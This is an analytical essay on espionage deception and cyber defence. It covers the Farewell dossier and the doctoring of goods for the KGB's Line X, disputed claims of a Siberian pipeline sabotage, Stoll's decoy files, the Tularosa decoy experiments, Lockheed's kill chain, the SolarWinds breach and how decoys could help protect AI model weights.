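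Many of the Pentagon's 1985 figures are the Soviet commission's own. The Pentagon did not name its source, but Vetrov's papers are a likely one. Each year in the early 1980s, the collectors obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents, and more than 5,000 military research projects benefited. Documents about the F-18 fighter saved Soviet radar and aircraft designers about five years. Soviet chipmakers copied an Intel processor so closely that they kept most of its part number.

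Not all of this was theft, since about 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified. Companies or governments still restricted some of those. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate the savings, but the Pentagon thought the totals were conservative.

Weiss and the Pentagon seem to disagree about how often the collectors succeeded. Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the Pentagon says Soviet collectors as a whole met about one-third each year. Both could be right, because an unmet entry could stay on the list. If collectors meet a third of the outstanding entries every year, then after three years they have met

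1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

of the original list. The entries still outstanding gave Weiss his opportunity.

### Supplying Line X with faulty goods

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that American intelligence supply Line X with products it was looking for, altered to appear genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey and Reagan liked the idea.

The shopping list made doctoring products practical because it let the Americans put the right product where a Soviet officer was already looking. Otherwise, they would have had to guess which of thousands of products he might try to buy, or offer him something he had not asked for and make him suspicious. A doctored machine also has to satisfy the engineers who ordered it, unlike a decoy file on a computer, which only has to attract an intruder. The list helped here too, because it showed what Soviet industry lacked, and an engineer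 who has never had a working example of a machine may not notice that his copy is faulty. Vetrov had also named the officers, so the Americans knew many of the people who would be carrying the goods.

According to Weiss, the CIA's project leader compared Vetrov's material with export licence applications and other intelligence to find ways into the Soviet supply chain. American companies helped prepare the doctored goods. The FBI handled the work inside the United States and the CIA handled it abroad. The Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss says that rigged computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory.

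He believed that the United States could not lose. If Moscow noticed nothing, the goods would fail. If a double agent warned the KGB, the Soviets would probably start to reject everything Line X collected, including the genuine items. The argument is clever, but it overlooks two problems. A forewarned buyer may instead test things more carefully, and a fake that can pass inspection has to be close enough to the real product that the thief may learn something true from it.

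Weiss proposed the programme and knew the people who ran it, so his account is good evidence that it existed. His account of its results is weaker, because his notes cite books and a conversation with the head of NASA, but no government record of what any altered product did.

The Americans had also lost the person best placed to tell them what Soviet engineers thought of the doctored goods. Vetrov's job had been to assess what Line X brought in. At about the time Weiss met Casey, he killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park and stabbed a woman, in circumstances that remain unclear, and the authorities arrested him. The list of requirements was also going out of date, because the commission issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed ones every year.

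### The expulsions of 1983

Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments about Line X. On 5 April 1983, France expelled 47 Soviet diplomats. *Espionage* (Pontaut, 1983), an article in the French magazine Le Point, reported that Mitterrand had followed industrial espionage closely and wanted to stop the KGB's "technology snatchers", at least for a time.

Two years later the same magazine instead attributed the expulsions to a discovery made in January 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). The French had found Soviet bugs that had been on six teleprinters at their Moscow embassy since late 1976. The two explanations are compatible, since the bugs may explain why France acted when it did, and the dossier how it knew whom to expel. But some of the names may have come from elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping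 on high-tech industries and military bases* reported that French counter-espionage had known them for at least three years, which would be before Vetrov's first delivery.

Other governments acted more quietly. The United States sent home three Soviets in April 1983 for trying to obtain secret technology, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Canada expelled two more that September. The Christian Science Monitor's *2 Soviet envoys expelled from Canada for spying* (1983) reports that the foreign minister withheld the news for several days to protect Canadian embassy staff in Moscow from retaliation.

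Weiss credits the American briefings with the "expulsion or compromise" of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and with the collapse of Line X in Europe. That wording includes officers whom Western services had only identified, so the figure is not a count of expulsions.

Expelling these officers closed the channel that the deception used. While a known Line X officer stayed in place, the Americans could try to put altered goods in his way, and Moscow would accept them because he had sent them. Once he went home, the West had to start again with an unidentified successor. Mass expulsion also warned the KGB that the West had its staff list, which gave it good reason to re-examine whatever those officers had supplied. By Weiss's reasoning that suspicion was useful too, but the West could cause it only once, while an undetected channel could keep delivering altered goods.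 If France had expelled the officers in 1981, the Americans would have had far fewer people to deceive. Instead, they had about 15 months between the meeting with Casey and the French expulsions.

By then there was less to gain from waiting to expel the officers. Vetrov was in prison and his list was going out of date, while every officer left in place could still steal genuine technology along with the doctored kind.

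It is less clear how much the expulsions reduced Soviet collection. Weiss writes that the heart of it "crumbled and would not recover". Yet in September 1985 the Pentagon still called the Soviet programme a success story. It expected the collectors to meet more than 5,000 requirements in 1981–85, up from about 3,500 in the previous five years. This does not prove Weiss wrong, because some of the Pentagon's figures may predate the expulsions and it was arguing for better protection of Western technology. But Line X was only one collector. The GRU probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several defence ministries, and Weiss says that some military intelligence officers escaped exposure.

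The 1985 report was itself a form of disruption because it showed companies what the Soviets wanted from them. It ranked the 100 largest American defence contractors by how often Soviet requirements had named them, with General Electric first, Boeing second and Lockheed third. Publishing so much of the Soviet requirements list also revealed to Moscow that the West had read it, which would have made the same trick harder to repeat.

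### Did doctored software blow up a pipeline?

The best-known story about the dossier comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) quotes the main passage. In Reed's account, the United States refused to sell the Soviet Union software to control a huge new gas pipeline, so the KGB sent an officer to steal some from a Canadian supplier. Vetrov's material had warned American intelligence, which altered the software with Canadian help before the KGB got it. The software was designed to run normally for a while, then reset the pumps and valves until the pressure burst the pipe's joints and welds.

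Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He dated it to the summer of 1982 and said the CIA had approved publication, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. The columnist William Safire spread the story further and credited Weiss with the explosion in an article that the Taipei Times (2004) reprinted.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in Siberia's Tyumen region in 1982, called the story rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he says Reed must mean a fire near Tobolsk that April. A government commission blamed the builders for not putting in a bend to let the pipe expand and contract, and for not weighting it down in the marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe expanded and rose to the surface. At night it shrank and snapped, and the flames set fire to a second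 pipe 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and workers replaced the damaged sections within a day, during which the city of Chelyabinsk had no gas. The pipeline did not supply Western Europe, and Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year. Another KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, told the newspaper that the service had checked its secret purchases thoroughly.

Both men had an obvious motive to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. But Pchelintsev's account is detailed, and the April date is hard to reconcile with Reed's story. Weiss did not propose his plan to Casey until January, which left about three months to alter the software, let the KGB steal it, and wait while Soviet engineers installed it and ran it without trouble. The April fire was therefore almost certainly not sabotage of the kind Reed describes. A summer explosion would have allowed more time, but nobody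 has identified one. Unredacted puts the explosion around Halloween, which does not match Reed's date.

Weiss's 1996 essay also casts doubt on the story, because it mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no software and no explosion. He may have left them out because they were still secret. He died in November 2003, a few months before the book appeared, so nobody could ask him about Reed's version. The CIA's approval of the book does not show that the story is true, since an agency can agree that a memoir reveals no secrets without confirming that it is accurate.

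By 2013 the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government records, had found no American government document about the explosion, and its blog, Unredacted, had to rely largely on Reed's memory. Yet Reed says that infrared satellites detected the blast and that it alarmed the military, and such events normally leave records. The available evidence supports the existence of a programme to supply faulty goods, and Weiss says some of them reached a gas pipeline. The account of the explosion comes from Reed alone, and parts of it are probably wrong.

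### The costs

While investigating the stabbing, the Soviet authorities discovered Vetrov's spying and executed him, in 1983 according to Weiss and in January 1985 according to later accounts. The deception did not expose him. But if the later date is right, he was in Soviet custody when France expelled the 47 diplomats, and the expulsions may have helped the KGB see how much he had disclosed.

The case also damaged trust between the allies. When information from the dossier surfaced in France in 1985, Mitterrand suspected that Vetrov had been a CIA plant testing whether France would share what it learned. According to Weiss, this suspicion was mistaken, and Mitterrand dismissed the head of the French service, Yves Bonnet, because of it.

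Faulty goods can hurt people who have nothing to do with espionage. The chemical plants and tractor factory on Weiss's list employed ordinary workers. Soviet industry also copied Western samples for mass production, so a flaw planted in one machine could reappear in equipment that nobody had meant to sabotage. An AI company that gives false answers to customers it suspects of copying its model takes a similar but milder risk, because some of those customers may be innocent.

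Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, objected more broadly in the newspaper's *Farewell Dossier* that causing a massive explosion on Soviet territory would have been an act of war, and that Moscow might have taken it for a nuclear attack or replied in kind. His criticism assumes that the explosion happened, but Reed's story shows that the danger would have been serious if it did. Reed wrote that American air defence officers feared a missile launch or a small nuclear detonation until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry, a reassurance that Soviet officers would not have had.

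Nobody has a reliable measure of what the deception achieved. Soviet plants were badly organised and had poor quality control, as Weiss acknowledges, so a stoppage at one is weak evidence of sabotage. The two insiders disagree about whether the Soviets found out. Reed says they eventually realised that they had been stealing bogus technology and no longer knew which equipment to trust, and that creating this doubt was the purpose of the operation. Weiss says they never detected the programme. If he is right, it did not achieve the purpose Reed describes.

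Weiss also cites Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote that the Soviet Union trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. It was already more than ten years behind when Directorate T began work. Doctored chips may have widened the gap, but so may the export ban of 1974, the loss of the Line X officers and the weaknesses of Soviet industry.

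## Decoy files at Berkeley: catching an intruder who sold to the KGB

The Americans who deceived Line X had a list of what Soviet engineers wanted. In 1986, staff at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California deceived a computer intruder without such a list, because they had recorded the words he searched for. The laboratory did open scientific research and had no classified projects. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had just become one of its computer managers, led the hunt. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the hunt worked.

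### An account with no billing address

That August the laboratory's accounting program showed a 75-cent discrepancy, according to Sifton in *Hunt the hacker*, a review of Stoll's later book about the case. Someone had created a user account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines. Laboratory staff deleted the account, but then saw someone with a system manager's powers trying to alter the accounting records.

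The intruder had used a bug in a popular text editor to plant a program that the computer then ran with full privileges. Telephone records later showed that his attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed him.

The laboratory let the intruder in and watched him for 10 months instead of fixing the bug and changing the passwords, which would have been the usual response. Stoll gives several reasons for this, including that the laboratory could not be sure of removing him from all of its hundreds of networked computers. The intruder could also have reached MILNET, the American military's unclassified network, by other routes, and nobody at Berkeley would then have seen what he was doing.

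### Watching without being noticed

Stoll's team attached printers and personal computers to the incoming lines. Because this equipment sat outside the computers under attack, even an intruder with a system manager's powers could not detect it. An alarm paged the operator when someone used an account name that the team knew the intruder had stolen. The operator could disconnect the intruder if he began deleting files. If he started to copy something sensitive, the team could spoil the copy without revealing that they were watching, by adding noise to the line that looked like an ordinary network fault.

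The intruder searched the laboratory's email for signs that someone had discovered him, so the staff discussed the case by telephone and left false messages for him to read. He also disconnected whenever he saw that a system manager was logged on.

The printouts showed that the intruder tried about 450 computers, most of them at military bases and defence contractors, and entered more than 30. He could reach only 220 of them, and he got into 11 of those, about 5 per cent, using obvious account names and passwords. He presumably entered others with passwords he found in users' files and mail. Once inside, he searched for words such as "nuclear", "sdi" and "norad". Only five sites told the laboratory that they had noticed an attempted break-in.

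Tracing him was slow because he seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes. The trail led first to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems he was using to make long-distance calls at the company's expense. When the contractor restricted its modems, he came in by other routes, which technicians traced to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up line in another German city. They needed him to stay connected longer so they could trace the call to an individual telephone.

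### The invented missile-defence files

The intruder had been searching for "sdi", the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, so the laboratory wrote decoy files about it. They looked like official memos on how computers would support the research, and came with a mailing list and form letters offering further documents by post from a fictitious secretary. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Caper Culprit Caught* credits the idea to Martha Matthews, a law student who later married Stoll.

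The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for the German technicians to complete the trace. Stoll needed time to identify him, so he prolonged the intruder's stay, which defenders usually try to shorten.

The files produced a second piece of evidence some months later, when someone in the United States wrote to the fictitious secretary asking to join the mailing list and requesting classified information. The secretary's name appeared only in the bait, so what the intruder read in Germany had reached a contact in America, which the telephone trace could not have shown. The FBI had used bait documents in a similar way against Judith Coplon, linking her to material she had no good reason to carry.

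### Finding someone to make an arrest

The laboratory could watch and deceive the intruder, but it could not arrest him in Germany. Stoll found that most agencies thought the break-ins were serious, but none had clear responsibility for them. A common reply was "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." Police forces showed little interest until he could put a figure on the loss, and federal support was hard to get once the trail left California. The FBI became much more interested when new computer-crime laws gave it grounds to prosecute. Stoll ends his paper by thanking the FBI, the Air Force's investigators and the German federal police for their help, so the difficulty was mainly delay.

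The intruder was Markus Hess, whom Time's *A Bold Raid on Computer Security* calls "the Hannover hacker". In 1990 a West German court convicted Hess and two associates, Dirk Brzezinski and Peter Carl, of espionage for the KGB and gave all three suspended sentences. The KGB may not have received much for its money, at least from the sessions Stoll recorded. Stoll judged that Hess had uncovered little that was not already public, although his finds included summaries of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. Neither the summaries nor the database that held them was classified.

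Watching Hess put other people at risk, because he used the laboratory's system to attack other sites while the laboratory left it open. Stoll's team alerted the managers of threatened computers, but he admits that the laboratory might have been legally liable for the damage. Hess tried not to destroy anything, yet he unknowingly caused a physics experiment to lose data. Before anyone noticed him, he had also entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment, and Stoll believed he could have seriously injured a patient. Watching an intruder on machines that control equipment is risky because he may cause harm without intending to.

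### Why a decoy alert is usually right

The accounting error was a weak clue because it could have been a bug or a clerical mistake. Even after finding an intruder, the team assumed for some time that he was a Berkeley student. The alarm on the missile-defence files was much stronger evidence. Stoll had made the files readable only by their owner and a system manager, so a curious colleague could not open one by accident, but Hess could open them because he had stolen a manager's privileges.

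Staff have no legitimate reason to touch a good decoy, so an alert rarely comes from ordinary work. Most other alarms detect unusual behaviour, such as a login at night, so honest people often set them off.

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and an intruder has taken over one of them. In a given week, an anomaly detector has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the hijacked account, but it also flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. A decoy file has only a 50 per cent chance of attracting the intruder, but just one innocent user in 100,000 opens it. These figures are invented, but they show how the two kinds of alarm differ:

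| | Anomaly detector | One decoy | Three decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catching the intruder | 90% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Innocent accounts flagged, on average | 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are the intruder's | 0.9% | 83% | 74% |

The single decoy misses intruders more often than the anomaly detector, but the defender can act on its alerts at once. With the anomaly detector, he must first rule out about a hundred innocent people while the intruder keeps working. Adding decoys closes most of the gap in detection and produces few extra false alarms. The last column assumes that the intruder has an independent 50 per cent chance of opening each file, which is optimistic because someone who recognises one decoy will probably recognise others like it.

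Careless placement can ruin the advantage. If a search tool opens the decoy on behalf of one innocent user in 1,000, the company gets about 10 false alerts a week, and only about 5 per cent of the flagged accounts are the intruder's. FDD (2021), an American think tank, tested decoys for a week at a small nonprofit organisation. Its report treats any activity on a decoy account as a sign of a breach, which goes slightly too far. But even an imperfect decoy is worth having when compared with the report's figure of 150 days for the average time to detect an intruder.

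### The Tularosa experiment

Stoll succeeded once, against one man. The best controlled test of decoys used professional "red teamers", whom organisations hire to attack their own networks. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the attackers got.

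In all, 139 red teamers took part, and the analysis covers 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a private copy of the same simulated network, playing a hostile group that had already gained a foothold and now wanted information. The network had 50 real computers. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered a scan much as real machines did but never gave way to an attack. The researchers also told about half of the participants, whether or not they faced decoys, that there might be deception on the network. This produced four groups:

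| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks each reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, on average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows computers, and the researchers had deliberately left some machines open to it. They counted the alerts afterwards by running each participant's recorded traffic through a standard intrusion detector.

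Decoys slowed the attackers. Participants who faced them targeted about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for those who did not. Of the commands aimed at a particular address, 52 per cent went to a decoy. Since half of the machines were decoys, these professionals avoided them no better than if they had picked addresses at random. Thirteen people stole valuable files when there were no decoys, compared with six when there were, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

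Attackers who faced decoys and had been warned about the deception made the least progress of any group. They set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes, compared with about 21 for those who had no warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning prompted people to look for the deception, and one participant said he had wasted a lot of time doing so. Those without a warning tended to blame their tools or themselves and kept repeating attacks that could not work. A company may therefore lose little by disclosing that it uses decoys, as long as it does not say where they are.

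The evidence for bluffing is weaker. Some participants who heard the warning but faced no decoys still blamed their failures on deception, and their group reported fewer successes than the group that heard no warning. But the warning alone had no statistically significant effect.

Every participant who faced decoys triggered an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This is less impressive than it sounds, because sending any data to a decoy triggered an alert, and most attackers begin by scanning the whole network. An intruder who has a stolen password and knows which machine he wants may not scan anything.

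The experiment was also easier on the defenders than real espionage would be. More than half of the participants normally had a week or longer for such work, and nobody risked arrest or the loss of an operation by being careless. The researchers ran many comparisons and left out non-significant ones for lack of space, so one or two of the smaller effects may be due to chance. On the other hand, the decoys were simple, and commercial products can let an attacker believe he has broken in, which should hold his attention longer.

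### Evidence beyond Tularosa

Tularosa tested false machines rather than false files like Stoll's. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested deception on the computers themselves and gave participants a specific set of data to steal. The deception was effective at preventing them from completing the theft, and it left them more confused and surprised. This result is more relevant to the owner of a secret design, though the experiment again used a virtual network.

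Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has provided the newest evidence from working organisations, through trials with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of deception products. The trials suggest that decoys can find new kinds of threat and uncover intruders who are already inside, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. But the NCSC also found that organisations had trouble measuring results, and that without data and context the products gave them noise. The trials therefore support using decoys but don't show how many intrusions they catch in practice. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics* warns that decoys could also give companies a false sense of security. If nobody has touched a decoy, the network may be clean or the intruder may have gone somewhere else.

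### Who gets past a decoy

Only one Tularosa participant correctly identified a decoy machine, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes. But an intelligence service has far longer than a day, so it can compare a suspicious machine with others, notice that nobody ever logs on to it, and leave it alone. Hess was patient enough to create an account on one computer and leave it unused for six months. If the staff had discussed the bait by email, he would probably have read about it.

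Decoys work best against people who have to search for what they steal. An employee who steals the documents he works with every day doesn't need to open unfamiliar files. Klaus Fuchs would not have touched a decoy at Los Alamos, because he was giving away his own calculations.

An insider may also know which files are false. Stoll's laboratory trusted its staff and disclosed the operation to those who needed to know, which was reasonable when the intruder was calling from outside. If one of them had been working with him, the bait would have failed. A company worried about its own employees has to limit who knows which files are decoys, while preventing everyone else from deleting them or relying on them by mistake.

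### Decoys at AI companies

An AI company could plant a false access key where an intruder would look for passwords, or put a false weights file beside the real one. The key is particularly useful because any attempt to use it sets off an alert, which can reveal that an intruder has already read files the company thought were safe.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives draft requirements for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. It adds AI-specific guidance to a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That catalogue has an entry for decoys, but the draft does not include it and has no control for decoy credentials or decoy weights.

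The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs, and states that many other controls are necessary. A company can plant a decoy in much less time, so the omission of decoys does not imply that they were considered and rejected. Even so, a developer working from this draft alone would find no advice on where to put a decoy, how realistic to make it or which employees should know about it.

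Decoys would fit well with the draft's other rules, which confine the most sensitive weights to isolated systems that run only approved programs and ban interactive coding there. No approved program should need to open a fake weights file, so an alert from that file would deserve immediate attention. The draft's main barrier to theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave those systems. This limit is meant to work even if nobody notices the attempt, and a decoy would alert defenders to it.

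False research memos are the closest match to what Stoll did, but they are harder to use safely. His laboratory had no missile-defence programme that the invented memos could disrupt. An AI company's researchers read one another's work, and they could lose weeks to a convincing account of a training method that does not exist. Restricting who can open the memo, as Stoll did, would protect most of them, but then only an intruder who had gained unusual privileges could set off the alarm.

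## Long network intrusions: Lockheed Martin's kill chain and the FireEye breach

Markus Hess worked largely by hand, trying obvious passwords on one computer after another. By the 2000s, state hackers were targeting the same companies for years with repeated, carefully prepared attempts. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, was a regular target, and three of its staff, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), turned that experience into a method in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They objected to the usual practice of waiting for a break-in and then fixing the flaw that had allowed it. They wanted defenders to study every attempt from beginning to end, including those that failed, and use what they learned against the next one.

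### Seven stages and six responses

Hutchins and his co-authors divided an intrusion into seven stages and called the sequence a "kill chain", a military term for the steps between finding a target and striking it. They then listed possible responses under six verbs from American military doctrine. To detect a step is to notice it, to deny it is to prevent it, and to disrupt it is to interrupt it once it has begun. Degrading slows the intruder down, deceiving misleads him, and destroying damages his means of attack. Their examples, in plainer terms, are:

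| Stage | What the intruder does | Detect | Interfere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets, for example from conference websites | Website visitor records | Firewall (deny) |
| Weaponisation | Packs a remote-control program and an attack on a software flaw into a file such as a PDF | Network monitoring | Network filtering (deny) |
| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB stick | An alert employee | Web filter (deny), virus scan in transit (disrupt), holding messages in a queue (degrade) |
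| Exploitation | The attack code runs | Monitoring on the computer | Patch (deny), blocking data from running as code (disrupt) |
| Installation | The program installs a "backdoor" so that he can return | Monitoring on the computer | Confining programs to one area (deny), antivirus (disrupt) |
| Command and control | The infected computer contacts his server for orders | Network monitoring | Firewall (deny), network filtering (disrupt), slowing the connection (degrade), redirecting it (deceive) |
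| Actions on objectives | Copies data or moves to other computers | Audit log | Limiting traffic (degrade), decoy (deceive) |

Hutchins and his colleagues gave no example under "destroy". A company is not normally allowed to attack an intruder's computers, and deleting malware from other people's machines is a job for governments with legal authority. The paper also gives no example of denying or disrupting the theft at the last stage, though encryption can sometimes do this. A company that first notices an intruder at this stage has few options left. It can plant decoys, as Stoll did, or limit how fast data leaves.

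### Three emails in March 2009

The method depends on indicators. Some are simple facts, such as an internet address. Others, such as a "hash" (a short fingerprint of a file), are calculated from data. The most informative describe behaviour, such as a backdoor contacting a certain kind of server at regular intervals. Each indicator can lead analysts to an event that contains new indicators.

Hutchins and colleagues illustrated this with three emails that reached Lockheed Martin in March 2009:

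| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Aerospace institute committees | Missile-defence conference | "Celebrities Without Makeup" |
| Sending account | Account A | Account A | Account B |
| Internet address used to send it | Address 1 | Address 2 | Address 2 |
| Attachment | PDF | PDF | PowerPoint |
| Software flaw | Known, no patch yet | Same flaw | Previously unknown |
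| Encryption of the hidden files | Method X, key 1 | Method X, key 1 | Method X, key 2 |
| Backdoor and control server | Same | Same | Same |

The 3 March email used the name of a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. It went to only five people, all of whom had received similar malicious emails before. Opening the attachment would have installed the backdoor while displaying a harmless form copied from the institute's website. Adobe had announced the flaw in its PDF reader two weeks earlier but did not release a patch until 10 March. Lockheed's analysts caught the email and analyzed the attachment.

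The next day's email had a new subject and different recipients, and it came from a different internet address. The defenders blocked it because much of the rest was the same, and they recorded what had changed.

In his email of 23 March, the intruder changed nearly everything a recipient would see. He also used a "zero-day", an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch on 12 May, 50 days after the email arrived, so prompt patching could not have fixed the flaw in time. But the intruder sent the email through the same address as on 4 March and reused the encryption method and backdoor, and Lockheed's staff stopped the attempt at delivery.

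The reused internet address came from an email that the company had already blocked. A team that just deleted blocked emails would not have recorded it. Studying blocked attacks is the strongest part of the method, because most security teams have little time for attacks that did no harm.

The case is limited evidence because company staff chose it from their own files and did not report how many other attempts got through. The intruder also kept the same backdoor and server for almost three weeks, whereas a more careful intruder would have changed them.

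### One broken stage

The intruder has to complete every stage, while the defender needs to stop only one. Suppose the defender has just a one-in-ten chance of stopping him at each stage, and the chances are independent. The intruder then completes all seven with a probability of

0.9^7 ≈ 48%.

Hutchins and his co-authors concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to what most people in the field believed. But a persistent intruder tries again, and if the odds stay the same each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 96 per cent. They argued that defenders can learn from every failed attempt. If those lessons halve the chance of success with each new attempt, the overall chance falls to about 68 per cent. Most of that comes from the first attempt, before the defender has learned anything.

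What defenders learn from an intrusion is also less useful once the intruder changes his tools. Hutchins and his colleagues expected this, but thought the expense of replacing everything for each attempt would discourage attackers. A rich intelligence service may accept that expense. It can also replace only what is easy to change, such as addresses, so defenders have to look for habits that are harder to give up.

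An employee who steals data skips most stages of the chain. He does not have to deliver a malicious file to his own computer or exploit a flaw in it. If the last stage is the only one that can stop him, his chance of success in the example above rises from 48 to 90 per cent. An outsider with a stolen password also skips several stages.

The victim also can't see some stages as they happen. The intruder builds his malicious file on his own computer, so Lockheed could study that stage only from what arrived. It learned about the reconnaissance afterward, from the copied form in the attachment. The problem is much worse when the intruder works through one of the victim's suppliers, as FireEye discovered in 2020.

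### FireEye and the unfamiliar phone

FireEye was an American security company that governments and large firms hired to investigate break-ins. Its staff needed a password and a code from a registered phone to log in remotely. In late 2020 its security team noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. They asked the employee, who said the phone was not his. An intruder had stolen his password and registered the phone to supply the codes.

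A second phone registered to an employee's account is a weak sign of an intrusion, since employees often replace their phones, but checking takes only one call. When FireEye noticed one, it called the employee. In December 2020 it announced that a state had stolen tools its red teams used on clients' networks.

FireEye's investigators traced the earliest signs of the intrusion to a server running Orion, a network-management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. When they took the program apart, they found a backdoor in an official update that carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The intruders had broken into SolarWinds and added the backdoor to the update. The first tainted updates had gone out in spring 2020, and thousands of customers had installed them, including several US federal agencies. The intruders used the backdoor to go further into only a small fraction of these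 networks. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

SolarWinds' customers could see very few signs of the intrusion in the early stages of the kill chain, because the backdoor arrived in a routine update that their own administrators installed. The useful signs appeared later, when the intruder contacted his server and began using stolen accounts. FireEye's detection of the intrusion supports the claim that one mistake can expose an operation, though by then the intruder had stolen the company's tools.

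The discovery also let FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy respond at the command-and-control stage. They took control of a domain that the backdoor contacted and used it to make many copies of the backdoor shut themselves down. This did not remove other backdoors that the intruders had already installed, so the victims still had to search their networks.

### A remedy for stolen tools but not for stolen weights

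Although FireEye could not get its stolen tools back, it could make them less useful. When it announced the theft, it published a large set of free detection rules that security products could use to recognise the tools. It also listed the known software flaws that the tools exploited, so that other organisations could check whether they had patched those flaws. Attackers who used the tools unchanged risked setting off alarms wherever defenders had installed the rules. They could still rewrite the tools, which takes work, or learn from how FireEye had built them.

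This remedy worked because a hacking tool has to run on a victim's computer, where the victim can look for it. Stolen AI model weights run on the thief's own computers, where a published fingerprint of the file would not help anyone detect it and no patch can disable the model. A fingerprint might help if the file appeared on a public download site, but a state that wants the model for its own use would have no reason to post it, and further training would change the fingerprint anyway. The owner can only build a better model and wait for the stolen one to become outdated.

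### What dwell time measures

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. The most widely quoted figures come from M-Trends, the annual report of Mandiant, an incident-response company that belonged to FireEye in 2020 and now belongs to Google. The median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a short summary of press coverage. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives medians of 11 days for 2024 and 14 days for 2025.

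The median dwell time falls as Mandiant investigates more extortion cases, so the drop since 2015 does not mean that defenders now find spies ten times faster. Extortionists encrypt a company's files and then demand money, which ends the dwell time even if the company had noticed nothing. Suppose Mandiant investigates five espionage cases in one year, lasting 60, 90, 122, 200 and 400 days. The median is 122 days. The next year it investigates five espionage cases of the same lengths and six extortion cases lasting 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 days. The median of all 11 is 10 days, although defenders took just as long to find the spies.

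The median espionage intrusion in 2025 lasted 122 days, by coincidence the same as for North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers under false identities. Organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of all cases, up from 43 per cent a year earlier. Briefly reports that an outside body told the organisation in another 34 per cent. In the remaining 14 per cent, the attacker probably announced the intrusion.

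Even the espionage figure covers only detected intrusions, so better detection can raise it if defenders start to find old intrusions they would once have missed. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days mainly to intruders who stay hidden longer, often on devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways.

### BRICKSTORM and the missing records

In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe intrusions into American law firms, technology companies and software providers, which they attribute to hackers with suspected links to China. The intruders used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and remained undetected for 393 days on average. This figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the medians in M-Trends.

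The intruders put the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that share the same hardware). Most monitoring software will not run on such equipment, and many companies do not keep a full list of it. The intruders then used genuine passwords, which they had probably captured on the appliances, to move to other systems. They usually kept two or more infected appliances in reserve, so closing one route did not end the intrusion.

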